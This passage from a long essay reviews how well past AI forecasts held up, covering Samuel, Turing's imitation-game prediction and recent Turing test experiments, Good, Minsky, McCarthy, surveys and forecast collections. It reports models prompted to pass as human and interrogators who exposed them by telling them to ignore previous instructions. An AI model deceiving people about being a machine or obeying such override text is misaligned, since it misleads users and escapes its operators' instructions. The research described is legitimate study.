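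This is a fair description of a mobile phone that has begun to turn into a smartphone. Samuel was much less sure of the numbers. In April he predicted that by 2004 the pocket computer would have 16 thousand bytes of memory and the home computer at least one million. Just over three months later, in August, he raised these figures to 128 thousand and ten million and moved the target year to 2000. Even the larger figure for the pocket computer was far too small, but the mistake hardly matters, because the forecast was about what people would carry and what they would use it for.

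He also repeated some forecasts from 1963 with a later date. People would be able to browse the fiction in a central library from home, look up the previous day's tin production in Bolivia, or watch any film ever made, for a fee, "since Hollywood will still be commercial". The speed of light would limit the largest computers, so people would split big calculations among many machines, as they now do for large AI systems.

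He was "much less sure" where AI research would be in 2000 and left that prediction as an exercise for his audience, hoping they would feel obliged to make it come true. But a few minutes earlier he had made a forecast about machine learning, which he had just called the most distressing failure on his 1984 list. He had said that the public databases of 2000 would learn from experts and from their own experience of dealing with the public, though a panel of experts would probably have to approve what they learned.

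### Why Samuel forecast computers better than AI

Knowing more about computers than about AI can't be the whole explanation, because Samuel was a pioneer of machine learning, and his forecasts did worst in that field. He also knew hardware well. IBM hired him in 1949 to rescue its vacuum tube production, and he nearly lost his job by insisting that the company give up tubes and make transistors. Later he had to stop his managers from switching to transistors too early.

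Computers could become faster and cheaper through a long series of improvements, none of them essential, made by companies already competing to sell them. They could already do accounting, so that use would spread as prices fell. But conversation required an idea that nobody had, and Samuel had no way to estimate how long it would take to find. He still predicted conversation within twenty years, although he could see that the idea was missing. He had written in 1962 that existing machines could probably outperform people in most mental work if only programmers were clever enough.

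His hardware forecast also left more room for error. A speed increase of 100 to 1,000 times in twenty years means doubling at a steady rate somewhere between about every three years and about every two, and any rate in that range would have made him right. He gave no range for learning and conversation, which he expected to be solved by 1984.

Samuel's explanation was that AI researchers had neglected learning. In the April draft he blamed graduate students who wanted quick theses, professors with too many students, and companies that lured good researchers into building commercial systems. Sponsors were impatient too. ARPA, the US military's research agency, had set a five-year schedule for work on speech recognition, and he had objected at the time that the work would need ten.

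Samuel could not blame a shortage of researchers, as Simon had over chess, because he said that AI had received much more research than he had thought possible in 1963. He said much of it was good, yet his predictions were "nearly as far from realization" as when he made them. He complained instead about where the effort had gone. Even if he was right, he had spent those years in the field and might have expected students to want quick theses. He also argued that deadlines seldom produce results in research, which is a good reason not to predict when a discovery will be made.

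He was much better at identifying the problem than at predicting when it would be solved. He pointed out that children learn to talk whether or not their parents try to teach them, and that nobody puts the necessary information into their heads. He concluded that computers would not converse properly until researchers treated conversation as a learning problem. The programs that eventually did so, including ChatGPT, learned language from enormous amounts of text.

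## Turing's forecast for the year 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers "with a storage capacity of about 10⁹" to play what he called the imitation game. The computers would play well enough that "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of telling the players apart after five minutes. He also made a looser prediction that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted."

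### The game and the 70 percent

In Turing's original game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In most modern versions, called Turing tests, the interrogator questions a machine and a person who both claim to be human.

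An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time. Turing's forecast allowed up to 70 percent, so a machine could meet it by fooling the interrogator in 30 games out of 100 and still be fairly easy to detect. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that the figure was a prediction about machines around 2000. The standard for winning the game was instead the comparison with the man and the woman. Researchers now usually set the pass mark at 50 percent, where the interrogator does no better than chance. The forecast is easy to misstate, and *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) gives it as a probability of more than 70 percent that a computer would pass.

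Turing's reasons had a lot to do with storage. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, so playing the game would not require a new kind of machine. He also thought people underrated computers because the ones they had seen could store so little. He defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, now called its number of bits. The Manchester computer had about 165,000 bits, so his forecast allowed for growth by a factor of about 6,000.

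A billion bits is 125 megabytes. Ordinary home computers could store that much well before 2000, but the programs Turing predicted did not exist by that year.

### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs that ran from 1991 to 2019, was the closest thing to a test of Turing's forecast in 2000. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) report in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that conversations lasted between 5 and 25 minutes, depending on the year, and that no program ever won the silver medal, which required fooling half the judges. Turing's forecast required only 30 percent, so the unclaimed medal doesn't quite prove him wrong. But no known result from around 2000 reaches 30 percent, and in June 2012, for Turing's centenary, the BBC's *Alan Turing* reported that scientists had not yet built a machine that could pass his test.

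Two years later the organizers of an event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a program had passed the Turing test. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and the organizers based their claim on the 70 percent figure. Temtsin and colleagues object that the organizers mistook a prediction for a pass mark. That is a good objection to the claim that the program passed, but 70 percent is still the right threshold for judging the forecast. If the event was a fair trial, Turing's forecast came true in 2014, 64 years after he made it.

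The better objection is that Goostman's persona, a boy writing in his second language, excused it from much of what the game is supposed to test. Judges who believe they are talking to such a child will forgive clumsy English, gaps in knowledge and odd changes of subject, the faults that usually expose a program. One disputed public event is also weak evidence that an *average* interrogator would do no better than 70 percent.

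### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, changed the results within a few years. In an online game called "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players talking to a model identified it correctly only 60 percent of the time. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, conversations lasted five minutes, and participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time. Both results beat Turing's figure, but each player spoke to only one partner and so could not compare a person with a machine.

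*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025, restored the direct comparison between a human and a program. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the witness and a program side by side, with up to five minutes for both conversations. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

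Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included some background, such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, to check that the interrogators could recognize a weak opponent.

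| Program | Prompt | Interrogator picked the program as human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | 79% |

The first four rows meet Turing's figure. GPT-4.5 with the persona far exceeded it. Interrogators judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human almost three times out of four.

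ELIZA's score shows how low Turing's threshold was. Among the Prolific participants, this 1960s program won 20 of 73 games, and two more wins would have put it above 30 percent. Some interrogators judged it to be the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. That reasoning depends on experience with modern chatbots, so we can't infer that ELIZA would have done as well in 2000.

Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators took for the human 59 percent of the time. LLaMa scored 56 percent again, and ELIZA fell to 17 percent.

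### Whether the 2025 result counts

If it does, the forecast came true 75 years after Turing made it:

delay ratio = 75 ÷ 50 = 1.5

Temtsin and colleagues call such claims premature. They ran the game with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and in 37 games only one interrogator failed to identify GPT-4-Turbo. They also had men imitate women, as in Turing's original game, as the benchmark he had proposed. Interrogators needed more than five minutes for either task, so Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short games explain the earlier successes.

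This is a serious argument about whether machines can win the imitation game, but it is much weaker against the forecast, because Turing specified five minutes. GPT-4-Turbo is also older than the models that did well in San Diego. The objection applies more strongly to Jones and Bergen's use of the time, because their interrogators had to divide five minutes between two conversations. In the 15-minute games, interrogators had more than seven minutes for each conversation and still did no better than chance against the models.

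Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit and used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. They ran their test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English. Of 36 final judgments, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count. Even if all three had been right, the interrogators would have scored 56 percent. Many of them took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. In the 23 exchanges where they relied on it, they were right twice.

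The sample is small, and the model had the advantage of being able to match the length of the human's answer. The experiment also bears on the complaint that the persona prompt, rather than the model, produced the result. Temtsin and colleagues compare earlier persona prompts to Goostman's childish character. But Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own prompt and, apart from the instruction about length, used what it wrote. The persona was also a slangy young adult, who would not get the same allowance for bad English as a foreign child. In any case, Turing forecast that people would be able to *program* a computer to play well, and writing a prompt is a way of programming one.

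Turing's storage estimate is a bigger problem for the forecast. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at the usual 16 bits each. That is some 6,500 times what Turing said would be enough, and the Manchester computer fell short of his estimate by about the same factor. ELIZA was probably the only program in the San Diego experiment that would have fitted on the machine he described. The event he forecast was the interrogators' failure, and the storage figure was his estimate of what that would take, so it is fair to say that the forecast came true late, with a ratio of 1.5. On the strictest reading, which treats the storage figure as a condition, it is still unresolved.

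Turing's forecast took 1.5 times as long to come true as he predicted, which is far better than Simon's ratio of 4 for chess. Their errors in years were much closer, since Turing was 25 years late and Simon 30. Turing's ratio is lower mainly because he allowed 50 years and Simon allowed 10.

Turing's numbers make this forecast much easier to judge than Simon's forecast about music, which named no critics and no level of approval. Anyone who doubts the San Diego result can run the game again. But Turing never said who the average interrogator was. With the minimal prompt, LLaMa fooled the Prolific participants 47 percent of the time and the undergraduates 26 percent, so it met his figure only with the first group.

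### A century for the unrestricted test

Turing sounded more cautious in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion recorded on 10 January 1952 with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. He now described a test in which a jury of people who were not experts on machines would question a single hidden player. Accounts of the programme quote him as agreeing with Newman that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance if no questions were barred.

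This is consistent with his 1950 forecast. Fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes is much easier than fooling a jury no matter what it asks, so Turing could reasonably expect the first by 2000 and the second no earlier than 2052.

Turing's 1952 forecast is too vague to judge because he gave no percentage or time limit. The Finnish participants could ask whatever they liked for as long as they liked. If that was an unrestricted test, the machine stood a chance after 74 years, and Turing was too pessimistic. But a determined jury would be harder to fool. In San Diego, the most successful interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few people thought of doing so.

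### Speaking of machines thinking

Early in the 1950 paper, Turing called it "absurd" to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think. Yet his second forecast is about how educated people will talk, and only something like a poll could check it. He did not say how many people would have to agree for it to come true.

Turing's forecast that people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted had not come true by 2000, and it is doubtful even now. People who use chatbots say casually that the program "is thinking" while they wait for an answer, and nobody corrects them, but someone who makes the claim seriously should still expect an argument. The title of *Can I say, now machines can think?* put the claim as a question in 2023, and Temtsin and colleagues were still disputing the evidence in August 2026. If the forecast is about serious claims,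 it is unresolved, with a ratio of elapsed time to forecast horizon just above 1.5.

People disagree about whether passing the test would show that a machine thinks. Turing's best argument for it was his reply to Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that nobody can check another person's feelings either, and that we follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would dismiss the machine's answers as an easy trick if it kept giving good ones.

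The philosopher John Searle objected that the test measures behaviour, not understanding or consciousness. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review comparing brains with neural networks, makes the same objection. A defender of Turing can answer that we have only behaviour to judge other people by too. But we also know that other people have brains and histories like our own, which gives us a reason to believe they think, regardless of how they answer questions.

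The test is also a flawed measure of intelligent behaviour. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that it discourages a machine from showing too much intelligence, because inhuman cleverness would give the machine away. Turing knew this. In his sample dialogue, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100, and Turing later explains that a machine would make such mistakes on purpose.

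Most of the San Diego conversations were unlike Turing's examination on the sonnet. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though only GPT-4o can write a passable sonnet and discuss it. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how well a player matches the interrogator's idea of a human being. Their results fit this explanation much better than the view that the test measures thinking, which would imply that GPT-4.5 is a better thinker than most of the people it beat.

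## Early dates for human-level machines

Turing forecast when a machine could pass for a person in a five-minute conversation. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with him as a wartime codebreaker, tried to date a much bigger advance, human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Good made four forecasts in eleven years and usually said how unsure he was, so the forecasts show how one well-informed person's views changed.

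### I. J. Good's four dates

Good made the first forecast in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The company printed the lecture six months later as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central date.

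The guess applied only if somebody built such a brain within the next hundred years, which Good called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose he put that chance at 60 percent, and thought that a brain built within the century had an 80 percent chance of arriving by 1989. The overall chance he gave to a brain by 1989 would then be 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, so he would have thought it slightly more likely than not that his range would pass without one.

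The human cortex's five billion neurons were a reason to doubt his forecast. In its favour, electronic parts might work a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, engineers could choose between designs intelligently, unlike evolution, and computers had already achieved some limited success. These three points are reasons to think an artificial brain is possible, but they don't show that it would take twenty years rather than fifty.

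Good believed that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to being able to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

Good described the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million in human form, so the main problem was to build a machine with "the latent intelligence of a small lizard". A machine with the potential of a baby would cost many times as much, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. He expected all this in 1978, "for what it is worth".

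He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He gave no margin of error for the date, although he can hardly have known it more precisely than the cost.

Good admitted in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he again thought it probably did not. If it did, he expected machines to be "merely fantastically useful", which he meant as the disappointing outcome. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This describes the chatbots of a few years ago fairly well, but not the programs that settled open mathematical problems in 2026.

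Good's best-known forecast is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. He had written the first draft by April 1963 and had evidently abandoned the 1978 date by then. He expected instead that people and computers working closely together would achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants for further development.

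Good did not think the new target was much harder to reach than a useful brain. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. So the change of target explains little of the change in date.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Muehlhauser found a more specific date in the same article, "c. 1994 ± 10".

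| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine that could design a better one | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 |

Between 1959 and 1970, Good moved his central date 15 years later. His expected wait grew from 20 years to 24, though it would have shrunk to nine if work had gone as he first expected. He was right to move the date, but he did not become much less sure of it. The longest wait in his range was 2.25 times the shortest in 1959 and 2.4 times the shortest in 1970.

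No machine in 2026 far surpasses the cleverest people at every intellectual activity, so the forecasts of 1965 and 1970 are unresolved, with delay ratios already above 1.7 and 2.3. The 1962 forecast is also unresolved, with a ratio of 4 so far. The result of the 1959 forecast depends on what "really useful" means. If ChatGPT counts, the artificial brain arrived in 2022 and the ratio is about 3.2. If the brain must be able to start Good's explosion, it has not clearly arrived. The 1965 forecast is the easiest to defend, because "more probable than not" may mean a chance only slightly better than even, and forecasts made at those odds often fail.

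Good's prediction about the design was much more accurate. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that performed enormous numbers of operations in parallel. He thought the network would learn the meaning of language through reward and correction, as a child does, so its builders would not have to solve every problem of semantics first. Today's language models are very large neural networks that run on highly parallel chips, and their builders did not give them a theory of meaning. However, they learn mostly by predicting text, and they don't use the miniature radio transmitters that Good suggested for connecting the neurons.

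### Minsky's forecasts of 1961 and 1967

Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, was as optimistic as Good but gave vaguer dates. "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", he said in 1961, adding that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky was 33 at the time and died in 2016, so "our lifetime" meant 55 years in his case. Nobody can score the forecast, because he said only that machines "may" surpass us, which allows for the possibility that they won't.

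At a panel discussion from the same period, Minsky said it was still possible that the IBM 704, with more memory, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories and did not claim to be a computer expert, replied that Minsky had made "nice bets" but asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone of the 2010s is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

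In 1967 Minsky, no longer hedging, was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

Minsky's forecast had clearly failed by then. People can disagree about whether it has come true since, because he did not list the compartments of intellect or say how many are "few". Someone could argue that it came true in the past year or two, with a delay ratio of about 2, because machines now converse, write programs and prove theorems. Others could reasonably disagree, because people still choose most of the problems and check the answers.

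### The quotation in Life magazine

On 20 November 1970, Life magazine printed a far more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky. It appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by Brad Darrach about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

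The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, says that Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and put out a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck describes a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

The rest of the article makes this easy to believe. Darrach misspelled the robot Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with the right equipment Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, gathering rocks and laying planks across crevices, but according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the project and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, but that the team was changing computers throughout his visit and had not demonstrated anything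 to him. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context.

Minsky's published views also give reason to doubt the quotation. In 1967 he expected success within a generation, which meant by the 1990s. The date in the quotation for a machine of average human intelligence, 1978, is about fifteen years earlier, and there was no breakthrough between 1967 and 1970 to explain the change.

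It is still unsettled whether Minsky was misquoted. Raphael's complaint covers "many" of the quotations, and nobody has shown that this was one of them. Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. For a decade, Good had been publishing the idea of a machine that rapidly improves itself, so Minsky could have said something similar in conversation.

Minsky's memory of his own views is less convincing than his denial that he said the words. In the 1997 interview he said he had believed in "realism", as summed up in John McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. That does not fit his conviction in 1967 that a generation would be enough. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's range is from 1981.

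Minsky immediately denied the quotation, and the article it appeared in is unreliable, so it should not count as his forecast. People still repeat it as his. For example, *This week in The History of AI*, a feature on the website AIWS.net, attributes it to him and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog".

### McCarthy's "five to 500 years"

McCarthy's own version of the range appeared in a 1977 article, in which he told a reporter, "I believe it'll take five to 500 years." He said progress would require "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. The next year he gave the same range for domestic robots. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, had made a similar joke in 1960. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own until 1980, which left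 perhaps fifteen years in which people and computers would think best as partners. Licklider wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

McCarthy had not always been so cautious. Hans Moravec says that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and in 1968 McCarthy made a ten-year bet on a chess program. With the range he gave in 1977, he acknowledged that nobody can schedule a discovery, but the range extends to 2477, so it cannot be proved too optimistic before then.

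McCarthy's forecast ruled out only the arrival of human-level AI before 1982, and he was right about that. He did not indicate which later dates were more likely, but someone deciding whether to fund a laboratory or train for a job needs to know whether twenty years is more plausible than two hundred.

A forecaster can spread the probability evenly over every year from the fifth to the five-hundredth, or evenly over each doubling of the time, so that the event is as likely to take 10 to 20 years as 100 to 200. Both methods are natural, but they give very different forecasts.

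| | Every year equally likely | Every doubling equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 20 years | 3% | 30% |
| Chance within 50 years | 9% | 50% |
| Even odds reached in | 2229 | 2027 |

On the first reading, McCarthy was among the most pessimistic forecasters of human-level AI, and on the second he expected it about as soon as many people do today. He didn't say which he meant. His forecast would have been much more useful, while expressing just as much uncertainty, if he had added the year by which he thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving.

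### Michie's survey of 1972

So far the evidence comes from a few famous people. In 1972 Donald Michie, who had hosted the party where McCarthy made his chess bet, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Among other things he asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results:

| Expected wait | Share of answers | Period |
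|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

Nearly three-quarters of Michie's respondents thought human-level AI was more than twenty years away. Darrach had reported two years earlier that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among AI researchers. It may have been common among those he met, but only about a quarter of Michie's respondents could have agreed with it. Good's 1970 estimate of 24 years was also somewhat optimistic.

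The researchers Michie surveyed had seen more failures than Simon had by 1960 or Minsky by 1967, and some might have given earlier dates if he had asked them in the 1960s. Muehlhauser knows of no similar survey before 1972, or of another until 2005, so there is no way to measure how much opinion had shifted.

The 27 percent were wrong, and the 32 percent almost certainly were too. ChatGPT appeared in the fiftieth year, but few people would say that its first version had the intelligence of an adult. The remaining 42 percent have been right so far, but theirs was the easiest answer to get right because it had no end date and covered a wait of 600 years as well as one of 60.

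The median answer, which best summarizes the group, fell in the 20-to-50-year range. Since 54 years have passed, the group's delay ratio is only just above 1 so far, measured against the 50-year end of that range. The ratio for Simon's forecast that machines could do any human job within twenty years stands at 3.3. The ordinary members of the field forecast much better than Simon, even allowing for their twelve extra years of evidence.

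Michie did not ask how confident they were, so the survey tells us nothing about their calibration.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) was the first large attempt to study such forecasts together. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then also known as the Singularity Institute. Two MIRI researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

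Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecast was a range, and the year with even odds if the forecaster named one. If the only date was for a machine somewhat below or above human level, he used that date unchanged.

Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that these rules leave a good deal to judgement. For example, they note that "during this century" could describe a range or a deadline. Good's 1965 forecast, "within the twentieth century", has the same ambiguity. The forecast year is 2000, a horizon of 35 years, if the phrase is a deadline, but 1982, a horizon of only 17 years, if it is the midpoint of a range starting in 1965.

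Armstrong and Sotala used the dates to test two popular theories. The first, known as the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

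The second theory is that forecasters always say AI is fifteen to twenty-five years away, because such a date lets them claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong before they retire. They found some support for this theory. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34 percent) had horizons of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. Good's three dated guesses, made over eleven years, fit the pattern well, at 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. Simon's and Samuel's twenty-year forecasts would also have fitted.

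Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence. The cluster may exist because twenty is a round number, which people tend to choose when they have only a vague sense that something is neither imminent nor remote. About a third of the predictions fell within the band, so "always twenty years away" does not describe most of them.

They also compared the whole collection with the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and found an "uncanny" similarity in their horizons, meaning how far ahead they placed human-level AI. They thought recent forecasts might therefore contain the same errors as the failed ones. This argument is weaker than it looks because every forecast of human-level AI whose date had passed by 2012 had failed, so there were no successful ones to compare. The comparison could not show whether good forecasts also tend to have horizons of about twenty years.

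The spread of dates is better evidence, because experts' predictions were often fifty years apart and cannot all have been well founded. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* sensibly concludes that many of the forecasts must be wrong, but that the collection could still be informative.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because research on expertise shows that people develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but somebody who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may make that forecast once in a career and never learn from it. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between progress by "grind", which managers can often schedule, and progress by insight, which hardly anyone can schedule. McCarthy thought insight was needed when he said that Einsteins had to come first, and his very wide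 range of dates was at least consistent with that view.

### The error over experts and non-experts

Their most striking claim, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. It did have a column headed "expert authority", but as she explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), this recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a date. The label covered experts who relied on intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. It applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and the remaining 33 matched the number of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

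As a result, Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had each been counted as experts when they offered an intuition and as non-experts when they offered an argument. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, had been counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

Grace did not have time to reclassify all the forecasters by actual expertise. She published a new analysis by Armstrong, who had divided them into four groups. The first group consists of people who work specifically on building artificial general intelligence (AGI).

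| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These figures show large differences between groups, where the original paper had found none. Half of the predictions from outside the field were for dates more than 75 years away, compared with fewer than a quarter of those from AI researchers. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but he thought every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. That range is wider than the original one, so the new percentages are not comparable with the earlier 34 percent.

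The table doesn't show which group was right. AGI researchers may be optimistic because they understand the problem best. They may also have entered the field because they already thought success was near, while researchers who thought it centuries away worked on something else. This selection effect would produce the same pattern even if the optimists knew no more than anyone else.

### Whose forecasts people collected

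Muehlhauser found a more basic problem when he went through 65 forecasts from an edited version of the same collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who had met in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists about the future of technology. And 23 came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, had conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make 46 of the 65, or about 70 percent. (Muehlhauser gives 29 as the number of others, which must be a slip for 19.)

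The sources were also connected through MIRI. Its contractors had assembled the collection, and it had created the website LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the futurists from the mailing lists, had co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, such as researchers in machine learning, would have found a different set of forecasts. He came across several forecasts that the collection lacked. It had only three for the period from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, and all three extrapolated from the growth of computing power.

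So the collection provides very little evidence of how AI researchers as a profession saw the future. The familiar claim that the field's founders were far too optimistic is based on five of the collection's entries, or on quotations people happen to remember.

Muehlhauser read several histories of the field, traced many of the original statements, and concluded that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. Good's forecasts and Minsky's from 1967 support him, because both men published them under their own names. But Muehlhauser also found that people commonly exaggerate the hype in retelling it. They quote Simon on machines doing any human job but omit the passage about which jobs people would keep, and they quote Minsky from an article he denounced.

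He also noticed that the vast majority of early AI publications don't say how soon human-level machines would arrive. The researchers may have doubted that it would be soon and seen no reason to say so. Claude Shannon, who had taken part in the Dartmouth project, was one of the few to express such doubt, writing in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. That judgement has held up better than any of Good's dates, but a collection of dated forecasts omits it because Shannon did not name a year.

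## Critics who forecast that AI would stall

Pessimists also made forecasts about AI in the 1960s, and the best known is Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND, which hired Hubert to assess the AI research that Newell and Simon led. In his scathing report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared the field to the alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He later expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

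### Early success on easy tasks

Dreyfus started from Simon's 1957 predictions, which still had two years to come true. He found that pattern recognition had been difficult from the start, while game playing, problem solving and translation had seen some early success on simple tasks, followed by bold forecasts and then unexpected trouble. For example, Herbert Gelernter's program proved theorems of school geometry in 1959. The next year Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but none had done so by 1963.

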